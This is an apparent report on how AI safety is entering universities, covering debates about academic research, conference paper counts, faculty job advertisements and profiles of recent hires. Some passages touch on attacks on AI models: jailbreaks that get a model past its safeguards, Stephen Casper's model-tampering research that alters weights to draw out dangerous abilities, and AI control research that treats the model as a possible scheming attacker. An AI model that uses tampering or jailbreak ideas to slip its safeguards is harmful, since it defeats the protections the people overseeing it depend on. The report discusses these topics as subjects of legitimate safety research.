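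An undergraduate gave a mixed account of Yale, the sort of university Casper had in mind. Yale had money and several professors interested in AI safety. But top graduate students rarely chose its computer science department, and the undergraduates were often better researchers than the graduate students. One professor closely involved in hiring specifically wanted AI safety people, although the student wasn't sure he "really knows what AI safety is". This is one student's impression, but it is rare evidence that the AI safety label can help a candidate, even with a professor who may not be able to define the term.

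### The sceptics

Many people in the field doubted that it should be moving into universities. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, PabloAMC (2022) argued that it should, because the public relies on universities to tell knowledge from quackery and because writing papers forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. The replies contain some of the best arguments against the move.

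On 28 March 2022, Steven Byrnes disputed that a donor could buy more academic safety research by endowing a chair, though he had no objection to academics doing such research. A donor who funds a particular project under Steinhardt or Russell can judge it on its merits and compare it with projects elsewhere, but a chair in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities) comes with no project to judge. Byrnes expected universities to take the money happily, spend it on whatever their professors would have done anyway, and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs.

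This account of how universities treat restricted gifts is plausible. A department that already wants to hire someone in robustness or machine learning theory can appoint that person to the safety chair and spend its ordinary budget on something else. The donor would see a safety professor, but the amount of safety research might not change. However, Byrnes gave no example of this, and a donor could reduce the risk by agreeing on the research area or the first holder with the university in advance. Job titles can also hide safety work, as when Cambridge employed Krueger under the title of machine learning and he worked on extinction.

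Another commenter in the thread raised an objection to *The role of academia in AI Safety* that would apply even if universities were sincere. The commenter wrote that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but people need a solution in ten. Researchers who must publish regularly will study current systems and choose problems they can finish quickly, even if the main difficulties lie elsewhere. On this view, the field needs a few exceptional people who understand alignment deeply, and a larger number of competent researchers cannot replace them.

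Byrnes also questioned whether academics were better at solving problems once someone had defined them. He noted that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a trained network computes its answers. PabloAMC replied that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both examples are fair, and the disagreement is partly about what should count as interpretability. A similar dispute had followed *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), which counted academics whose work was relevant to safety, whether or not that was their aim. A commenter there thought that people with other aims probably wouldn't help much with some of the core problems.

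Byrnes ended up arguing, plausibly, that academia has a great deal of talent and money, and that it is worth persuading professors to direct some of it at AI risk. In his view, it doesn't follow that a particular person who already works on AI risk would do more good by becoming a professor.

### Leon Lang's prediction

In August 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a public subject, Leon Lang, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that academia's share of safety research would grow. He reasoned that most people who might want to do the research were already in universities, and that most new funders would support academics because that is the normal way to fund research. He expected academia to grow faster than non-profits and independent researchers and, with less confidence, faster than companies.

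Lang had written the post quickly on a train and didn't claim to have much evidence for it. At Amsterdam, one faculty member was planning a course covering scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Four others had started reading about existential safety with an open mind.

Commenters were more interested in what the newcomers would study. One expected academics to take up robustness and mechanistic interpretability more readily than "alignment qua alignment". Another thought students and advisers would favour near-term problems, because publishing in a serious AI venue usually required showing that something works or using theory to explain something already known. This commenter predicted funding for stopping chatbots from explaining how to build bombs, for privacy and responsible use, and for the kind of hazard analysis engineers already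 do on aircraft, but probably not for aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity.

Lang has since finished his PhD and become head of curriculum development at Iliad, where he is responsible for the content of the Iliad Intensive course.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most visible work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, released a count of the safety papers at all three since 2019. The team used a language model to sort the 55,794 accepted papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class covered misalignment and risks from the most advanced models. The model then assigned each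 safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

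The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year, so the final count will be higher than 999. The share of papers about safety is easier to compare with earlier years, because it has been similar at the three conferences. It has risen about eightfold since 2022, when Krueger made his forecast, and it rose most steeply in 2024, the year after Lang made his.

Krueger was right, then, that safety was becoming mainstream at top conferences. Some of the increase may come from authors changing how they describe their work. A paper on adversarial attacks whose abstract mentioned only "robustness" in 2020 might mention "jailbreaks" and "AI safety" in 2026, and a classifier given only titles and abstracts would be more likely to count it. Such relabeling would mean that the research grew less than the counts suggest, but it would still support Krueger's point, since researchers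 are unlikely to adopt a label they expect reviewers to dislike.

The topics only partly match what Lang's commenters expected. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Adversarial robustness has 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 286, so the three topics make up just over half of the total. But the second-largest topic is alignment training, with 457 papers on how to train models to behave as intended, and another 164 papers are on scalable oversight. Academic conferences clearly publish alignment research, at least in forms that researchers can test on current models. Only 34 papers are on scheming and deception, and nine are on AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. The sceptics' worry about what gets published still has some basis, although the count excludes a lot of safety work published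 as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts.

The team also searched the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements in the safety papers for a list of organisations, training programmes and funders dedicated to safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a connection and four did not. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one (about 16%) and 804 did not. Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside the organisations that built the field. The 2019 share is unreliable, since two papers more or less would change it a lot. The search also misses organisations that aren't on the list and credits placed in an appendix, but these errors would have to be very large to reverse the pattern.

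That is close to what Lang predicted but not the same, because the list of safety organisations mixes companies such as OpenAI with Mila, an academic institute, and a paper with no connection to the list could come from a university or an unlisted company. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three best-known AI companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the total. Universities probably wrote most of the rest. But these figures combine all eight years, so they can't show whether academia's share has grown since 2023, and they leave out the safety research that companies don't submit to conferences.

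### Why another count finds 30,000

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, has a far larger count. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, and that annual output grew by 315%. The conference count includes only 114 safety papers for 2019 to 2022.

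Part of the difference comes from the definitions. ETO's prominent clusters of safety research include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (the corruption of training data). The conference count classes fairness and explainability separately and excludes both from its safety total. A study of gender bias in a hiring algorithm would be a safety paper for ETO but an ethics paper in the conference count.

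A bigger reason the totals differ is how much literature each count covers. ETO draws on a large collection of articles from across the sciences and includes any with an English title or abstract, whereas the conference count takes only main-conference papers at three selective venues. Shares are therefore more informative than totals, which differ by a factor of more than 250. Safety makes up about 2% of AI research in ETO's estimate and 0.7% of papers at the three conferences from 2019 to 2022, a difference of about a factor of three. Both counts found safety research growing fast.

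ETO found that Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the largest producers of safety articles. Because the wider definition also counts articles on fairness and explainability, these totals don't by themselves show that the universities employ many safety professors.

### From papers to posts

Neither count measures faculty hiring. Students, postdocs and company researchers write a large share of machine learning papers, and one professor with a big group can co-author a dozen a year, so the number of safety papers could double without any university hiring new faculty.

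More papers in the field should still help a candidate who does apply. A committee member is more likely to have reviewed or cited similar work, and the department can choose from a larger number of senior researchers able to write an informed external letter.

But the same growth also means more competition for jobs. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose about fifteenfold. If the number of people seeking professorships on the strength of such work rose only fivefold, departments would have had to hire five times as many of them to keep each candidate's chances the same. Departments seem to be hiring more in AI. In *Computer Science Open Data*, AI has nearly caught up with systems, long the largest area of computer science hiring. But the AI figures include everyone from roboticists to people who build larger language models, so they don't show how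 safety candidates fared.

Krueger's forecast was about careers, and publication counts can test only the part about safety becoming mainstream. Testing the rest would require comparing the job offers received by candidates with similar records in safety and in other parts of machine learning. A rising share of conference papers on safety is compatible with safety candidates doing better than their peers, or with many of them competing for a few posts.

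## What departments have advertised for, 2023 to 2026

Departments have recently been opening fewer faculty posts, which leaves fewer for safety candidates to compete for. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, keeps the best record of these posts by analysing each autumn's advertisements for tenured and tenure-track jobs in computer science. His counts measure what departments wanted when they began searching, which may differ from whom they hired.

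### The size of the market

*Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) found that 423 institutions, 396 of them in the United States, were advertising posts starting in 2024. Wills gives the number of posts as 865 in the summary and 879 in the body, without explaining the difference. Both figures are estimates, because a fifth of the institutions advertised "multiple positions" or used similarly vague wording. Based on his earlier surveys of departments, Wills counts each such advertisement as four posts at a top-100 American graduate department and three anywhere else.

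To work out which fields departments wanted, he divides each post equally among the topics in its advertisement. If a department advertises one post and lists security, robotics, machine learning and human-computer interaction, each topic gets a quarter of a post. He then groups the topics into 16 areas. About 27% of the posts named no topic, and he leaves those out when calculating each area's share.

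| Posts starting in | Institutions | Posts | Share in AI, data mining and machine learning | Share in security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | nearly 1,000 | 18% | over 18% |
| 2024 | 423 | 879 | 21% | 18% |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | 21% |

The 2023 totals come from the previous edition, by Wills (2022). The 2026 totals are second-hand, from Blackwell's *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the job site AcademicJobs. Blackwell doesn't name the review he used, but it is almost certainly Wills's 2026 edition, because he reports a 33% fall since 2024 and 588 is 33% below Wills's 879. Wills collects advertisements until mid-November, so his count for posts starting in 2027 is due at the end of this year at the earliest.

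Blackwell's statement that AI "bucked the trend" of falling recruitment is true of AI's share of the market, but probably not of the number of AI jobs. If posts without a named topic were split among fields in the same way as the rest, departments advertised about 185 AI posts for 2024 and about 171 for 2026, a fall of roughly 8%. They posted most of these advertisements in the autumns of 2023 and 2025. Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences increased about sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, so competition for each job probably grew.

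### No category for safety

None of Wills's 16 areas is AI safety, and the topics he lists under them include neither "safety" nor "alignment". He puts responsible AI, explainable AI and AI ethics under AI, privacy and trusted computing under security, and formal methods and verification under theory. Public policy is in a miscellaneous group with music and atmospheric science. Since he lists topics as rare as music, very few computer science departments can have advertised for AI safety by name in autumn 2023, unless he recorded those ads under a related topic such as responsible AI.

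He also counts only departments that house computer science, so he would have missed any search by the statistics departments that hired the safety researchers Steinhardt and Veitch. He notes many searches by information schools and data science departments but leaves them out of the count.

A quarter of the institutions he did count named no field. Some of the most sought-after departments still advertise this way. Stanford University's *Computer Science Assistant or untenured Associate Professor* invites applicants from all areas of computer science, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford Computer Science Faculty Hiring* does the same for two posts starting in September 2027.

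### What safety sits beside

Departments that mention safety or a related topic usually list it as one of several research areas. The other areas are a good guide to which colleagues will recognise a candidate's work.

Among fields related to AI safety, departments have advertised most often for security. The University of Georgia has advertised two assistant professorships, one in AI security and one in system security. Washington State University's advertisement, *Tenured/Tenure-Track Faculty*, includes a search in computer security that lists "trustworthiness" as a related topic, along with privacy and wireless security. Someone who studies how to get past a model's safeguards fits well in a search like this, because security researchers already know how to judge the work. They would want to see a realistic attack, a measure of how often it succeeds, and a defence that survives a second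 attempt.

"AI security" can also mean using AI to protect ordinary computer networks, which has little to do with whether the AI itself is safe. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) offers several posts to people who work on "AI-driven cybersecurity or cyber operations", or on trustworthiness, explainability or fairness in AI. A candidate needs to fit only one of these two groups, so the college could fill every post with specialists in network defence.

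UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) is the tenure-track computing advertisement closest to technical alignment research. The department of electrical engineering and computer science lists "the interpretability and controllability of AI systems" and "security, privacy and safety for AI" as possible specialities. A researcher who studies how to keep a capable system under human control could apply under the first without using the word "safety".

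But the Irvine list has ten items. Five are specialities in the fundamentals of AI and five are application domains, including robotics, power grids and quantum information science. The department wants candidates who can contribute to both halves. If Wills counted each item as a topic, the one containing safety would get a tenth of a post, shared with security and privacy. Asking for an application domain also favours people like Sadigh and Fisac, whose work on safe interaction involved robots or cars, over someone who studies only language models. Irvine opened the search on 4 September 2026 and will review applications in December, so it is too early to know which half will matter more.

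CISPA, a German research centre for cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, advertised for *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027*. The advertisement lists the "security, privacy, and safety of AI models and autonomous agents", along with interpretability. It offers five years on the tenure track with funding for three full-time researchers, then a post equivalent to an endowed full professorship. The year before, the centre had advertised for *Tenure-Track Faculty in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (f/m/d) 2025/2026*. It may have run other searches in both years, so the two titles don't prove a change of direction. The new list also covers a large part of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, computer vision and generative models, so a computer vision researcher with no interest in safety could reasonably apply.

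The computer science department at CU Boulder treats safety mainly as a subject for researchers who prove properties of programs. It has sought someone in "Trustworthy and Scalable AI Systems" and connects reasoning about the safety and fairness of such systems with automated reasoning, a subject from programming languages and formal methods. This suits a researcher who wants guarantees about a system's behaviour, as Tegmark does, but is a poor fit for one who tests experimentally whether a chatbot deceives its users, because there is no specification of honesty precise enough to prove that the chatbot meets it.

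Other advertisements give too little detail to show what they mean by "trustworthy AI". Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor (EIP Trustworthy AI in the era of Large Language models* combines trustworthy AI with AI for scientific and engineering design. The University of Oregon's *Assistant Professor of Computer Science* (2025) is a general AI search that lists trustworthy AI as one of eleven subject tags, along with speech and data mining. The university later withdrew the post.

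Some advertisements may have been worded carelessly. The data science institute at UC San Diego has advertised posts in AI systems and security. Its second listing, *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor of Artificial Intelligence & Public Policy (JPF04399)*, also invites applications in "Artificial Intelligence Systems & Security", apparently because somebody copied the text from the first.

### Who would fit the Binghamton post?

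Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" first among five areas of interest for a job starting in September 2026. The School of Computing defines this area as "Adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection, and robust/secure AI systems." The other four are online harms, misinformation, the effects of AI on society (including bias and fairness), and machine learning for social media. The areas of interest "include, but are not limited to" these five, so nobody is formally excluded, though a given alignment researcher may not have a realistic chance.

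Someone who works on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, would fit without changing their research statement, because the work is adversarial and aims at robust systems. Someone who studies how criminals use chatbots to run scams would also fit, since generative AI misuse is among the topics under misinformation.

A researcher in AI control would have to explain more. Control researchers design safeguards to work even if the model itself is an attacker. A security specialist could recognise the method, but a committee that had bot networks in mind might find the idea of a scheming chatbot far-fetched.

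Lena Ortiz, the invented candidate who looks inside language models for signs that an answer is false, has a weaker case. Her method checks whether a model's internal activity conflicts with its answer, and most misinformation online comes without access to the model that wrote it. She might therefore do better to present her work as a route to accountability than as a way to catch generated misinformation. She would need to be ready for questions about what it has to do with society.

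Research on preference learning could suit Binghamton or not, depending on its application. An alignment researcher might study why a social media recommendation system that maximises clicks fails to give people what they want, which is a real alignment problem. The same researcher would have much less to offer Binghamton if they applied identical mathematics to household robots.

Researchers who work on scalable oversight or on the theory of how misalignment arises in training are the hardest to fit into the advertised areas. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose output people may not be able to judge even after reading it. A theorist who studies simplified neural networks would have to rely on the words "not limited to" in an advertisement's list of areas.

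The conference data give a rough sense of how much of the field Binghamton's definition covers. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming, the two topics closest to it, account for about a quarter of the safety papers. Interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight account for 55%, and the school lists none of them. Its list suits the position, which was for someone in AI and society. But a count of advertisements containing the words "AI safety" would include this one, even though most people who write safety papers would not be obvious candidates for it.

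Binghamton warns that sponsorship for an H-1B, the usual American work visa for skilled foreigners, may not be available, so some applicants could be ruled out regardless of their research.

### Posts with safety as the main field

Permanent jobs with safety as the main field are hard to find. The clearest example is the University of York's advertisement for a Lecturer in AI Safety, a post roughly equivalent to an American assistant professorship. The title alone is ambiguous, since "AI safety" covers driverless vehicles as well as misaligned models.

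The other case, in philosophy, is a tenure-track post with the speciality "AI Ethics or Safety", listed in *All active job listings* on PhilJobs, the main job board for academic philosophers. The department could therefore hire an ethicist who has never written about catastrophic risk. Still, the wording is more explicit about safety than Ohio State University's *Assistant Professor* listing, which gives the field as the philosophy of artificial intelligence and includes ethical and political issues without singling out safety.

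These two posts came from only five searches, all in English. Searching departmental archives, or job boards in Chinese, German or French, would probably find more, so two is a minimum and a poor basis for estimating the worldwide total.

The label is much easier to find on temporary jobs. In January, UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a one-year position, with a possible extension, for an assistant research scientist to lead research in "AI safety and well-founded AI" at CHAI. Oxford's computer science department has sought a research assistant to work on topics including safety alignment and jailbreaking, at a salary of about £36,000 to £39,000.

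The most specific advertisement is *Postdocs in Theoretical Foundations of AI Safety* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. It offers two years, with a possible third, to work on "Theoretical Model Organisms of Misalignment". A model organism here is a simple system that researchers build to have the fault they want to study, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. The group wants to use statistical physics to work out when training produces harmful behaviour and to derive quantitative laws for it. OpenAI's alignment team funds the posts through a programme of the UK AI Security Institute.

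A temporary post needs far less agreement than a permanent one. The group leader already has a grant for a named problem and needs someone to work on it. The leader doesn't have to persuade colleagues in databases that the subject will still matter in 30 years, and the university isn't promising to employ anyone for that long. However, the permanent jobs these researchers later apply for will mostly be advertised under other field names. A Chalmers postdoc could apply as a machine learning theorist or a statistical physicist, and would probably have to at most universities.

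Even a centre dedicated to catastrophic risk may use a different title for a post. The University of Cambridge advertised an assistant professorship in global risk and resilience at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with a closing date in February 2026. The post was initially funded for three years, so it wasn't a tenure-track job in the American sense.

### Why the lists are long

Departments often fail to fill their posts, which is the best-documented reason for advertising broadly. *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2019* (Wills, 2019) reports 147 survey replies from institutions that had been recruiting. Only 56% had hired at least as many people as they were looking for.

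Posts in a narrow field are harder to fill if the field produces few doctorates. The Computing Research Association compared the fields of new PhDs with those of advertised posts in 2018. Security accounted for 4% of the doctorates and 20% of the advertised posts. It made up about 14% of the posts filled, so some departments that wanted a security researcher must have hired someone else or nobody. AI safety is younger and smaller than security was then. A department that advertised only for alignment could end up with a short list of good candidates who all had better offers. Adding security, fairness and interpretability to the advertisement has no downside for the department and protects it against that outcome.

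The evidence that long lists come from internal bargaining is less direct. A single post often has to satisfy several research groups that each want another colleague, and a list lets every group believe it might get one. CU Boulder's advertisement spans computer systems, programming languages, software engineering, formal methods and AI, which could reflect either such a compromise or a sincere interest in interdisciplinary work. The University of Washington's guidelines list disagreement over focus as a common reason for failed searches, which at least confirms that colleagues argue about it. A long list can postpone the argument until the finalists visit, when the department has to choose between, for example, a security specialist and a fairness researcher after advertising for both equally.

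Departments also need people to teach. UC San Diego's security advertisement, posted on the job board of ISACA, an IT professional association, requires the new professor to teach undergraduates and graduates in the data science programmes. The professor is also expected to have a programme of "federally-funded research", which may be harder for someone whose field has relied heavily on philanthropy. In Ohio State University's repeat listing, *Assistant Professor Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the department welcomes people whose research or teaching could strengthen it in other areas.

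Small colleges have more reason to care about the range of expertise in a department, since each professor covers a larger part of the curriculum. In *CS Faculty Hiring*, for a post starting in 2027, Grinnell College says it is particularly interested in people whose scholarship would widen the department's range. That could help an alignment researcher, who is unlikely to duplicate anyone already there, but it would help a graphics specialist just as much if the college had none.

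### Hiring in clusters

In a cluster hire, a university picks a theme and recruits for it across departments, so a subject that no single department would put first can still get a post. Washington University in St. Louis plans to recruit more than 30 professors this way over three years across seven schools, and over 500 people have already applied, according to the university's *AI faculty search underway* (2026). More than 150 of its faculty took part in the conversations that shaped the plan.

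One of its four themes is "Agentic AI: governance, society and institutions". Agentic AI systems carry out tasks on their own, so the theme covers questions that safety researchers care about, such as who is responsible when an AI agent causes damage and what institutions should check before letting one act. The other themes are human values and creative practice, imaging science, and AI for science and engineering, none of which is technical alignment. Alignment researchers use "human values" to mean what a machine should learn to respect, whereas WashU groups the phrase with creative practice.

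The theme on agents could suit a lawyer, a political scientist or an economist better than most people who publish safety papers at machine learning conferences. Those researchers could still apply. Someone who designs tests for dangerous behaviour in AI agents could clearly contribute to governance, since regulators need such tests. But they would have to explain the work to a different audience from the one in a computer science search. Of the 11 professors on the WashU review committee, two come from the engineering school and nine from arts and sciences, law, public health, design, social work and business.

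## Who was hired, and under which label, 2024 to 2026

A department can advertise for security and hire someone who works on AI safety, or mention safety in its advertisement and hire a specialist in bot networks. Appointments are better evidence of hiring than advertisements, but nobody collects them in one place. The nine examples below cover the main labels but are neither a complete list nor a random sample.

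The years for Andriushchenko, Galke Poech and Shi are limits inferred from other dates, such as the end of a doctorate. A dash means the person's profile or announcement doesn't give that item. For Saphra and Damian, the institution's description comes from the Harvard institute they were leaving.

| Person | Year | Post | Institution's description | Own description | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
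| Stephen Casper | 2026 | Assistant Professor of Public Policy, Harvard Kennedy School; affiliate of Harvard's engineering school | AI safeguards, AI incidents and governance | Technical AI safeguards and governance | – |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | 2024 or later | Principal investigator, ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | – | All areas of AI safety and alignment | AI Safety and Alignment group |
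| Cristina Garbacea | 2026 | Tenure-Track Faculty and Chief Scientist, CISPA | – | Alignment, safety, robustness and transparency | CRISTAL Lab |
| Lukas Galke Poech | By 2026 | Assistant Professor, Mathematics and Computer Science, University of Southern Denmark | – | AI safety through interpretability | AI Safety & Interpretability Lab |
| Naomi Saphra | 2026 | Assistant Professor, Computing & Data Sciences, Boston University | Interpretability | – | – |
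| Alex Damian | 2026 | Assistant Professor, Mathematics and Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, MIT | Mathematical principles of how AI systems learn | – | – |
| Zhouxing Shi | By 2026 | Faculty member, Computer Science and Engineering, UC Riverside | – | Trustworthy AI, formal methods, language model training and reasoning | – |
| Chan Young Park | 2026 | Assistant Professor, School of Information, UT Austin | Aligning AI with diverse human values | Aligning models to particular communities, cultures and individuals | – |
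| Jiaxin Pei | 2026 | Assistant Professor, School of Information, UT Austin | Emerging challenges in human use of AI | The future of a society of people and AI agents | – |

None of the nine job titles contains "safety" or "alignment". When those words appear, they are in the description of the research or the name of the group.

### Stephen Casper's search

Stephen Casper wanted a career in AI safety research before he started graduate school. He told Liron Shapira in a 2026 *Doom Debates* interview that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018 and dropped his other plans. In his last year as an undergraduate, he hoped to publish machine learning papers at a university or a non-profit and to work on preventing an "artificial intelligence apocalypse", according to The Harvard Crimson's profile *Stephen M. Casper* (2020).

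The label on Stephen Casper's work changed during his doctorate at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him. The Future of Life Institute's profile, *Stephen Casper*, gives his subject as "interpretable and robust AI". By April 2025 he was working on "technical AI governance", according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor profile for a Singapore conference on AI. Later that year, his home page described his work as technical AI safeguards and governance. He also announced there that he would be on the faculty market that fall for "CS and Policy professorships", so he was looking at policy schools from the time he made his search public.

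Casper's technical research is on model tampering. A developer usually tests a chatbot by asking for something dangerous and checking that it refuses. In a tampering attack, the tester first alters the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activity, and then asks again. If a small alteration gets an answer, the model probably had the dangerous ability all along. Tampering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Casper also trains models under attack so that their safeguards are harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, is about filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it.

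Casper presented *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep* (Casper, 2026) at the University of Maryland's computer science department on 9 April 2026. He discussed attacks and defences that a security researcher would recognise, as well as whether a company should release a model whose safeguards strangers can remove, which a policy scholar might care more about. In his abstract, he promised tools for protecting open-weight systems, followed by a discussion of how to make such research matter, including why the audience should watch the attorney general of Arkansas. The talk fell in the usual season for campus interviews, but the department didn't list it as a job talk, and departments invite outside speakers for many other reasons.

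Casper is now Assistant Professor of Public Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and a faculty affiliate of Harvard's engineering school. Shapira described the post as tenure-track. In 2022 Casper had recommended wealthy universities with weak computer science departments. Harvard is wealthy, but his post is outside its computer science department.

There seems to be no public account of where he applied, who interviewed him or what other offers he had, so he may have turned down computer science departments or never got far with them.

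His interests do give him a reason to want a policy school. He told Shapira that in 2022 and 2023 he came to think that governing AI well was a bigger bottleneck than inventing better safety tools. About half of his work is now on governance. If researchers made open-weight models about ten times more resistant to tampering in the next few years, he might leave technical research for governance entirely. His current plans for governance work include critical reviews of corporate self-regulation and national AI institutes, and research on predicting AI incidents, according to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*.

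Casper's favourite example is the history of image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, filters on user requests, and bans for people who misused it. Casper has looked for evidence that any online community regularly used it to make non-consensual sexual images, and has found none. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out that August. Its training data included a lot of pornography, and deepfakes spread despite OpenAI's precautions. Casper concludes that making one system safe does little to protect the world from other systems of the same kind. The example works well for image generators, where a rival caught up within four months, but is weaker for a system so expensive that few others can copy it.

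Casper might have been a poor match for a job advertised as alignment research. He told Shapira that he would like to halt research on getting smarter-than-human systems to do what their creators want, such as scalable oversight and automated alignment research. He exempts work that removes abilities from a model, which covers much of his own. He argues that alignment helps only if the developer is careful and well-meaning, and he expects most of the harm to come from developers who are neither, or from AI's wider effects on society. He also argues that companies can use alignment research to justify building faster.

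His last reason is the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people used them more. Suppose alignment research halves the chance that any one powerful system causes a disaster. If companies respond by deploying three times as many systems, the expected number of disasters rises by half. If they deploy only one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter. The argument therefore depends on how strongly companies respond, and Casper called a large response plausible without estimating it. Shapira disagreed mainly about whether people will have time to correct mistakes with AI. Casper expects that they will, but Shapira thinks a superintelligent system may not leave them any time, so a method for aligning it may have to work the first time.

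Casper's own university describes him differently. The Belfer Center (2026), the Kennedy School's centre for science and international affairs, lists his subjects as AI safeguards, AI incidents and governance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper* uses nearly the same words. "Safeguards" is a useful label for a policy school because it covers both technical defences in a model and rules that companies must follow.

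The Kennedy School has since advertised two more posts in technology policy, again without mentioning AI safety. Harvard Kennedy School's *Technology and Public Policy Search (open rank)* (2026) appeared on a job board in May. One post is for someone who applies new technology to public problems, with a preference for computer scientists or social scientists who use AI to improve public institutions. The other is in science, technology and global affairs, and "AI and autonomous systems" is one of its eleven listed fields, along with nuclear issues and quantum technologies. Candidates for both posts need a demonstrated interest in public or policy engagement, which computer science departments usually don't require. Nothing connects this search with Casper's appointment, but he had shown that interest as a writer for the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international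 statement of research priorities.

A policy school is an unusual place to train machine learning researchers, and training them was Krueger's main reason for becoming a professor. Casper's engineering affiliation may help, although the title alone doesn't show whether he can admit doctoral students there. He also supervises junior researchers through MATS, a training programme that pairs them with mentors, and lists "interest in academia" among the things he looks for.

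### Groups with safety in their names

Maksym Andriushchenko leads the AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His priorities, according to MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko*, include the risks of automating AI research, what might slow down AI systems that improve themselves, and new alignment methods. Few computer science job advertisements are likely to list the first two. As a principal investigator at two research institutes, he may not have needed the votes of department faculty in other fields, such as databases and networking.

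His training was more conventional than his current agenda. He completed a doctorate in machine learning at EPFL in Switzerland in 2024, and his thesis won the computer science department's prize for best thesis. He had also worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. An institute could have hired him for his general record in machine learning, his safety work, or both, and the two are hard to separate. Still, the host institutes were willing to use the words "safety" and "alignment" in the name of a group that looks permanent.

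Lukas Galke Poech has a more ordinary academic post as an assistant professor of mathematics and computer science at the University of Southern Denmark. According to the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *Team* page, he works on "advancing AI safety through interpretability". The lab is still setting up. Its postdoc and first doctoral student started in February 2026, and another student started in March. He came from representation learning, which studies how a model encodes its data, and then spent time at an institute for the psychology of language, where he drew on brain research to understand language models.

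He also leads a project on interpretability for "safe and trustworthy" language model agents, supported by the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The title combines three labels, so a funder interested in trustworthy AI and a student who cares about safety would each find their term in it. But the lab's name, like that of Lena Ortiz's invented alignment lab, is poor evidence of why the university hired him.

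Cristina Garbacea announced on 11 August 2026 that she would join CISPA, a German research centre, on 1 September as tenure-track faculty and chief scientist (Garbacea (2026), in *[Hiring] Launching CRISTAL Lab @ CISPA*). The name of her lab, CRISTAL, stands for "Communication, Reasoning, Intelligence & Safety for Trustworthy ALignment". Her first research area is building AI systems that reason reliably and follow human intent, values and preferences. Her second is safety, robustness and evaluation, including ways to anticipate failures before deployment.

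She chose the name after CISPA had offered her the job but before her first day, and announced it while recruiting doctoral students, postdocs and interns. Her start date fits CISPA's 2025/2026 search in AI and machine learning, though the centre may have had other searches open. If she was hired through that search, CISPA used a general label and she added "safety" and "alignment" herself three weeks before she arrived. A search in trustworthy AI would have had a label closer to hers.

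### Interpretability, theory and proof

Naomi Saphra, like Galke Poech, works on interpretability, but the announcement of her appointment doesn't connect her work to safety. She joined Boston University's Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences on 1 July 2026 (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*). She spent three years at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, researching how language models represent concepts and other information.

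Adversarial Concept Search, a recent project with other institutions, used the structure of a model's concepts to predict which kinds of problems would be difficult for it. A safety researcher could use such predictions to find dangerous failures early, a linguist or cognitive scientist could want them for other reasons, and a developer could use them to make a better product. Saphra and Galke Poech both study the internals of similar models, but they or their institutions describe the purpose of the work differently, so a count of safety professors based on public descriptions would include only Galke Poech.

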